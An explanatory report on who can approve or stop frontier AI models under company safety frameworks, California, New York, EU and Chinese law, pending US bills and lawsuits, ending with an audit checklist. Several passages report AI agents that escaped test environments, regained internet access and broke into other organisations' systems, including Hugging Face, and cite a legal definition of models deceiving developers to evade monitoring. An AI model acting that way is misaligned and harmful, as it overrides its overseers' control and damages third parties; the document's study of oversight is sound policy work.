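Anthropic handled a later ambiguity more openly. In version 3.0, its threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Although the RSO could have chosen a meaning without announcing it, Anthropic specified the first one in version 3.1 and published a redline. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its reading of the unclear rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute on the day it released the model.

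Someone has to be able to interpret a policy without a board vote on every unclear word, because nobody can anticipate every model when writing it. But an interpretation that exempts a model or decision from an approval requirement has the same effect as an amendment, so it should need the same approval. Anthropic could require the RSO to send any such interpretation to the board before relying on it, and to publish it afterwards. The RSO could still settle minor questions alone, such as whether "three months" means ninety days.

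## What governments can approve or stop under laws in force

Few legislatures have written a veto over frontier AI into law, though such a veto would be harder to remove than one in a company's framework. In California, New York and the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without any official's approval, and most of its legal duties are to publish or report information. China comes closest to requiring prior permission, but only for services offered to the public.

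### California holds companies to their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

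The framework has to cover ten subjects. These include how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision" to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the process. The law doesn't require a board vote, a safety officer or a second signature, so a company whose chief executive decides everything alone can comply in full by describing that arrangement. Naming no decision-maker would be riskier, because the attorney general could argue that the framework doesn't describe the company's governance.

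SB 53 can still make a company's safety framework legally binding. Suppose the framework of Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, requires the safety committee to approve a frontier model before the chief executive releases it, but she releases one without that approval. The attorney general can now sue Halden for failing to comply with its framework, where before SB 53 critics could have complained about a broken promise.

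Halden would also find it hard to hide the breach. By the day it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A false claim that the committee had approved the model would be another violation, unless Halden made it reasonably and in good faith. Staff who work on safety risks can report evidence of a violation to the attorney general, and the law forbids Halden from retaliating against them.

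But if Halden's framework had only promised that leadership would "consider the committee's views as appropriate", the chief executive could have released the model without violating the framework or the law. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company that gives its safety committee a real veto takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework.

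Halden could also change the rule first. A company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with its reasons. If the board deleted the committee's veto on 1 March, Halden could release the model on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the old version still applied because it was the published one, but the statute doesn't settle which version binds the company until the new one is published.

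#### Penalties and reports to the state

California's SB 53 doesn't itself let anyone stop a model. The statute doesn't mention an order to delay or withdraw a release, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general could perhaps seek such an order under the state's general law against unfair business practices, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. For the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A larger company might lose more than $1 million from a one-day delay, so the bad publicity of a lawsuit probably deters it more than the penalty does.

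SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when only its own staff use it. For internal use, the company instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The office has to keep the summaries confidential and has no power to reject one or halt the use it describes.

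Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them escape, so the attack might qualify if the agents deceived the company in the process.

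SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract required Halden to deliver a model by a certain date, Halden might argue that it no longer had to wait for its safety committee's approval.

### New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. This set a standard that the developer hadn't written and couldn't amend, but it didn't give the government an approval right, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and the attorney general could only have sued afterwards.

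Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the term "unreasonable risk", which a company would have had to interpret before each release with no cases to guide it. A legislature could have fixed this by defining the term.

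New York instead removed the ban. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original provisions with a text very close to California's. It requires a developer to withhold an unsafe model only if the developer's own framework does. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody can bring a case under it yet.

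The new version bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licensing rule, but the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the model's safety. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any payments the company owes.

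New York's law is stricter than California's in some smaller ways. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The new office that runs the law, part of the Department of Financial Services, must also agree before a company can replace the quarterly schedule for its internal-risk summaries, but this approval right covers only the timetable. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. It would be hard to interpret that power as a veto over releases when the legislature has just removed the only ban on them.

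The federal government opposes both state laws. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own, so the two laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

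### The EU lets the developer decide first

The EU AI Act covers more models than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to put the model on the market.

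Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, a signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model and, allowing a safety margin, determines whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they are. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

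The rule is less strict than it sounds because the developer sets the criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model meets the criteria. Suppose Halden decides to accept a model that gives amateurs "limited" help with a biological weapon, and then finds that its new model's help is limited. Halden may then release the model. The Commission could later challenge the criterion, the evidence or the conclusion, but the model would already be on sale.

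Signatories must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time a model goes on the market. It must justify their finding and describe how they decided to proceed, including any part outsiders played. The report could show the AI Office who approved the release, which the public often can't find out. But a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not see the whole argument until three weeks after the release.

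#### Who is responsible inside the company

The code is much more specific than California's law about responsibilities within a company. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for managing it, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking that it is adequate. The code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code's model arrangement |
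|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risk | Executives who also run core business such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run that core business |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

The executive who monitors risk can't also be in charge of the product. This separates some of the work that Fama and Jensen thought different people should do, and it partly addresses the worry about leaving safety to someone who answers for revenue. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer wouldn't fit the monitoring role if the officer also ran the company's research.

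However, the code doesn't give the monitoring executive or the oversight committee a veto. A company could fill every position in the table and still let its chief executive release a model over their objections, as long as the company had found the risk acceptable. Any power to stop the release would have to come from the company's own rules.

### The Commission can act after a release

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and get access to a model to evaluate it. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

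The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a measure it has requested under the article. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* therefore describes this as a power to require action. That seems right in practice, although the article's verb, "request", would normally suggest that the developer can refuse.

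It is still a reversal power, because the model stays on the market until the Commission acts. The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance and to use its formal powers only if those aren't enough. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The company would then be bound by its own commitments, as in California, except that the Commission can reject them before they become binding.

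The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission hadn't previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents.

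In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, the office found, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

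These cases may also settle how far the Act applies to a company's internal work. It exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's plans had told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, the Commission could recall a model from the market but might have no power over a dangerous test of an unreleased model. The Act's purpose supports the Commission's reading, since a developer can't manage a model's risks properly if it ignores everything before launch, but the wording of the exemption supports the experts'.

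### China requires clearance before a public launch

China regulates generative AI services through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most chatbots for the general public. The provider submits the materials to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office also reviews them.

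A technical document from February 2024 describes what the assessment should test. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking the model's output, and at least 90% of the sampled answers should be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The model should refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of ordinary questions, so that providers can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

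Article 17 of the measures doesn't explicitly require a provider to wait for clearance, and the older algorithm rules it refers to allow providers to file up to ten working days after a service begins. A draft from April 2023 had explicitly required the assessment before launch. Regulators have nonetheless treated clearance as a condition of opening to the public. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving official approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator had cleared 302 services.

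China has an approval right in practice, though it is less clear in the rule itself. If the regulator doesn't respond, the service normally has to wait. The authorities can also later order a provider to correct a problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

This approval mainly protects the government's control over what people read. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and other harmful speech, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a dangerous model internally without this clearance, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as offering a service. China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch, but reviewing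 a frontier model for catastrophic risk would take much more expertise than checking its answers to a list of questions.

### US federal testing is voluntary

No federal rule in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a secret test for advanced hacking skills. The government invites developers whose models reach the test's threshold to give it access to them for up to 30 days before release. The system adds to the voluntary testing agreements that some companies already had.

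The director of the NSA decides which models reach the threshold, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. For those models, the government can only invite the developer to give it access. If the government found a serious problem on day 20, the developer could still release the model on day 21. The order provides no penalty for releasing it or for refusing access altogether.

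The order, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), also rules out using this system as the basis for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit, which some summaries overstate, applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and it doesn't prevent Congress from creating a licence, as some pending bills would. The administration finished the details of the testing system in August but hadn't published them by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the government had asked of developers or what would happen after a bad result.

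Federal agencies can investigate AI companies under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act on a false claim about how a company approves its models even without a federal AI law. This power over deceptive claims does not give the agency a right to approve model releases.

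### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the nonprofits won, the judge would hold something close to an approval right, because the companies would need the court to lift or change its order before continuing.

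The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a traditional ground for stopping conduct that harms the community. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint challenges five practices, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape control. The complaint relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives.

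The claim about hacking looks the strongest, since laws against breaking into computers already exist and there are recorded attacks. Showing that developing superintelligence is unlawful is much harder, because no statute prohibits it and California's legislature chose a disclosure law instead. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they themselves lost money or property, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but a warning about a future system isn't an admission that today's conduct is illegal. No court had ruled by 13 November.

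Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that this request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson had said the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. This seems to be the pause that began on 20 September, when one of its models got internet access, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused it.

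Companies also face legal risk for slowing down together: a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order or statute requiring a slowdown would protect companies from that accusation better than a private agreement, because they would be obeying the law rather than coordinating with competitors.

### Permission, stopping power and disclosure

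| Law or route | Permission before release | Power to stop a model later | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | None in the statute; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Framework, a report by the day of release, summaries of internal risks, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None on safety grounds, though the company must have filed its ownership and contact details | None; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same as California, with incidents within 72 hours |
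| EU AI Act and code of practice | None; the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a developer that refuses | Notice of powerful models, and under the code a report by the time of release |
| China's interim measures | Yes in practice, for most public chatbots | Regulators can order corrections and suspend a service | Assessment and algorithm details, to the regulator |
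| US executive order of June 2026 | None | None | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days |
| November 2026 lawsuit in California | None | A judge could order a halt, but none had by mid-November | None beyond what the court orders in the case |

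## Proposals for government permission before training or release

Congress is considering bills that would let the government stop a company from developing or releasing a frontier model, a power that no American AI law now contains. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

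### Three bills and their defaults

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a licence that requires a developer to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator a full approval right. Independent verification organisations, not the government, would test the models. In September, Schiff had called for a law requiring every company to accept independent monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

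MONITOR would make it illegal to release a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's June order keeps testing voluntary, so the administration currently relies on pressure to influence developers. For example, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

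The FRONTIER Act is older and less strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The stated purpose of that first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, was federal oversight of both "development and deployment". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that called the bill unusually promising, noted that the bill would let the secretary suspend either activity.

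Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The government could still block a dangerous model, but the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to block a model would therefore have to argue that it was dangerous without being able to cite a rule it had clearly broken. The official would have more flexibility to respond to a new kind of danger, but the company would also have more room to dispute the decision.

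The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, presumably including an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

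| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the government can do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse to approve a release | The release waits |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model | The model probably goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow | The release probably goes ahead once the required tests are over |

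The last entry could create an unstated veto. If a company can't deploy a model until government evaluators have tested it, a shortage of evaluators can hold up the model without anyone deciding to block it. Congress could prevent this by giving the evaluators a deadline and letting the secretary extend it for a stated reason.

#### Who has to prove what

Suppose evaluators can't determine whether Halden's new model could shut down a power grid. If Halden needs a licence, it can't proceed until it persuades the regulator that the model is safe enough. If the official instead has only a power to block the model, the official has to make the case against it, and may well fail because the evidence is inconclusive.

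The wording of the standard can shift this burden. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a power under the SAFE AI Act to issue emergency orders stopping models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A model that keeps finding ways out of its test environment is a serious danger, but a company could argue that the danger isn't immediate until the model gets out.

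#### Deadlines, appeals and start dates

A deadline for the government to respond matters most under MONITOR, because never answering an application has the same effect as refusing it. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline in their account of the bill. If Congress treated sixty days of silence as approval, an overworked regulator would let models through by accident, and the approval right would become a power to object within sixty days. If silence counted as refusal, companies would need some way to force an answer.

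Unless a bill displaces it, the Administrative Procedure Act already lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", and to compel a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise "due process". People whom a wrongly approved model might hurt would find it much harder to sue, because they would first have to show an injury that was more than speculative. Appeals would therefore mostly correct decisions that were too strict.

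Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only 18 months after the president signed the bill. If the embedded evaluators are among those measures, the secretary would lack the people best placed to recommend a halt until then. An emergency power also depends on someone raising the alarm, and OpenAI took twelve days to connect its agents' regained internet access to the Hugging Face breach.

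#### Room for the states

All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, and a September draft by Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Without an override, a state could add its own veto. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, so a developer might one day need to satisfy both the federal and state governments.

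### Limits on how fast AI can improve AI

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling what a company does with a model before release, which a release licence doesn't do. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft also refers to requiring companies to "specify" these bounds. If that means companies propose the bounds themselves, CAISI's power depends on whether it can reject bounds that are too high.

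In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting the government block risky training. His plan would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Unlike the power to block, the waiting period ends automatically, without anyone having to decide that the safeguards are adequate. A laboratory that finished a model on 1 March could start using it for research on 30 May, regardless of what anyone had learned in the meantime, unless the government used its separate power to stop the training. The plan therefore protects against haste more than against a bad decision. Somebody would still have to judge whether a model was "much stronger" than the last one, and a company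 that made that judgement itself could avoid the wait by releasing several smaller improvements.

Even so, a fixed wait has an advantage over a review that depends on an official's confidence. It would guarantee evaluators time regardless of commercial deadlines, and it would cover internal use, which most laws in force barely address.

#### OpenAI's shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

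They suggested measuring models by their perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Evaluators multiply together the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, then adjust for the length of the text. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely words.

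Perplexity is easier to measure and harder to dispute than most capability tests, but it's a strange way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token, and they did so years before any model could do a day's skilled work. A limit set at human level would therefore have been far too low, and someone has to decide how far above that level is safe.

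Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI on the idea and published his company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The last concern is plausible because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

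The proposal's hardest question is who would decide whether to accept the evidence about safeguards. If each laboratory judged its own evidence, the arrangement would be a safety framework with a common threshold. If the laboratories judged one another, each would have a commercial reason to hold back a rival and a reason to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment later. An outside body would be better, but the laboratories would have to give it power over them and agree not to withdraw that power. A private agreement could also bring more lawsuits like the one that already accuses some laboratories of illegally agreeing to slow down.

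### A board over a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* goes further than any of the bills. It considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence and proposes a board with explicit voting rules and a graded sign-off for pauses. The board's authority would come from statute, so management couldn't remove it by amendment.

A board can require more votes for a long stop than for a short one. On a hypothetical board of seven, one member could stop work for two days, three could stop it for a month, and four could stop it until the board votes to resume. If each member independently has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger in the evidence, at least one will notice it 92% of the time, at least three 35% of the time, and a majority 13% of the time. A rule that required a majority for any stop would therefore miss most dangers. Under the graded rule,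 a single member who noticed the danger would have two days to convince the others.

The same rule also produces more false alarms, but each causes a delay of only two days. A board would need to limit repeated stops, or one member could use them as a permanent veto.

A board like this depends even more on its members than OpenAI's or Anthropic's does, because a single project has no competitor to compare it with and no other laboratory whose staff might spot the same problem. The people who appoint the board would hold much of the power over the technology. A company's founders or a president could abuse that power, and a statute could reduce the danger by dividing the appointments among several branches of government.

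### Boeing and the evidence behind an approval

A regulator can hold an approval right and still learn almost everything it knows from the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. It delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing, for example, still pays its own delegates and manages their careers.

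The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. An automatic system on the aircraft, called MCAS, could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In the original design, MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at lower speeds, but the FAA staff responsible for pilot training requirements didn't know about the expansion when they set them. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

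*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows how the delegation failed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

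Delegation wasn't the only cause. FAA officials also made poor decisions with information they did have, and the agency had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But the FAA's formal right to refuse approval didn't help much when the people who knew why it should refuse worked for the applicant. In December 2020, Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and by better protecting those employees from interference.

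In the AI bills, the equivalent choice is between private verifiers and government evaluators. MONITOR's verification organisations wouldn't be the developer's employees, which is an improvement on Boeing. But if developers could choose and pay them, a strict verifier might get no customers. The government would pay the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, who would see the model being built but still rely on the company to show them everything. The MCAS history suggests that, under either system, a company that changes a model after its assessment should have to tell the assessor before relying on the approval, because the safety of an early version is little evidence that a stronger later one is safe.

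### Objections to a government veto

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Companies that already lead the market can afford evaluators and lawyers, and can withstand a 90-day wait. A new competitor might not be able to, and the leaders would have helped design the rules that kept it out. The regulator would also hire from those companies, and its staff might hope to return to them. On this view, a licence could protect the leading companies from competition without making their models safer.

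Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that the bill might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This supports Sacks's suspicion of company proposals, but it's a poor reason to let companies regulate themselves, because self-regulation gives them more control than a captured regulator would.

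In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for the government, rather than AI companies, to set mandatory standards and require independent audits (ARI 2026). Congress can limit the harm to new competitors by applying the rules only above a high level of capability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so most start-ups would never need a licence. A new laboratory that joined them would need one, and it would have good reason to worry about rules that the existing laboratories helped write.

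#### Delay

Regulators who must approve models have a steady incentive to ask for one more test. They will probably face a congressional hearing if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they hold one back for six months, they will rarely hear from the patients it might have helped or the hospitals whose software it might have fixed. Meanwhile, developers in other countries would continue their work, and the safest American laboratories might wait longest.

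A review needn't slow progress as much as this suggests. If Halden finishes a model every three months and the regulator takes one month to review each, customers get every model a month late but still get a new one every three months, because Halden can train the next model during the review. Amodei's waiting period could slow development itself, because developers couldn't use the new model to help build its successor during the wait, though they could use older models. The proposal is partly intended to slow development. Neither answer deals with foreign developers, which an American law can keep out of the American market but can't stop from training models.

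#### Expertise

Company researchers usually know a model better than any official could, and the best of them earn far more than the government pays. If officials can't understand the evidence, they will either approve whatever the company recommends or refuse out of caution. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about an earlier blueprint that also relied on private assessors, writing that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

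A shortage of expert staff is a strong objection to a licensing law that doesn't fund them. But officials need only enough people to check the few claims on which a decision depends, not enough to match the whole company. The institute suggests that, with about five laboratories to assess, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Embedded evaluators would also learn about a model as it develops, instead of receiving a finished report. Liability for severe harm also helps, because it gives the company a reason to act on risks it knows about even when no official has noticed them.

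#### Power in the hands of the state

The most worrying objection is that a competent regulator could deliberately abuse its power. A government could threaten to refuse a licence unless a company made its model favour the ruling party, or it could approve a loyal company's model faster than a critic's. The Pentagon has already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the same administration had also controlled permission to release Claude, Anthropic would have had much more to lose by disagreeing. The SAFE AI Act would give the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

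Leaving the decision with companies also risks concentrating power, since a few executives would make it and voters can't replace them. But a government can use a licence to coerce a company in a way that it can't use a disclosure law. Congress could restrict refusals to listed catastrophic risks, require published reasons, and forbid the regulator to consider a company's politics or its other contracts with the government. It could also give the decision to a board whose members serve fixed, staggered terms, though the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's ability to protect officials from dismissal. A court could compare the published reason for a refusal with the evidence, but a company that needed its licence within weeks might give in before the court ruled.

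## How to audit a policy for who holds approval

A reader can find out who holds approval under almost any safety framework or AI law by asking the same ten questions about each decision it covers. The answers are often scattered, so much of the work is collecting them and noting which are missing. OpenAI, for example, put one power in an appendix and another in an agreement with California's attorney general.

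### Ten questions about each decision

An auditor should list the decisions that might need approval before reading any clauses. The list might include further training, internal use, public release, publication of a model's weights, a restart after a security incident, and a change to the policy itself. Someone who only reads clause by clause won't notice a decision that the company left out. For instance, OpenAI's frameworks didn't require anyone to approve the restart of the hacking tests on 7 July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

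For each decision, the auditor then records ten things:

| Record | Question to answer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who decides, and whose agreement must the decision wait for? | Passive verbs, and "we" |
| Verb | Can they approve, reverse, recommend, consult, learn or oversee? | An "approval process" with no approver |
| Trigger and its judge | What brings the requirement into play, and who decides that it has happened? | Undefined words such as "relevant" or "large-scale" |
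| Evidence seen | What does the actor read first, and who wrote it? | A report by the team that wants to go ahead |
| Timing | How long before the act does the actor get the evidence? | "Promptly" after the decision |
| Default on silence | What happens if the actor does nothing? | A review with no deadline |
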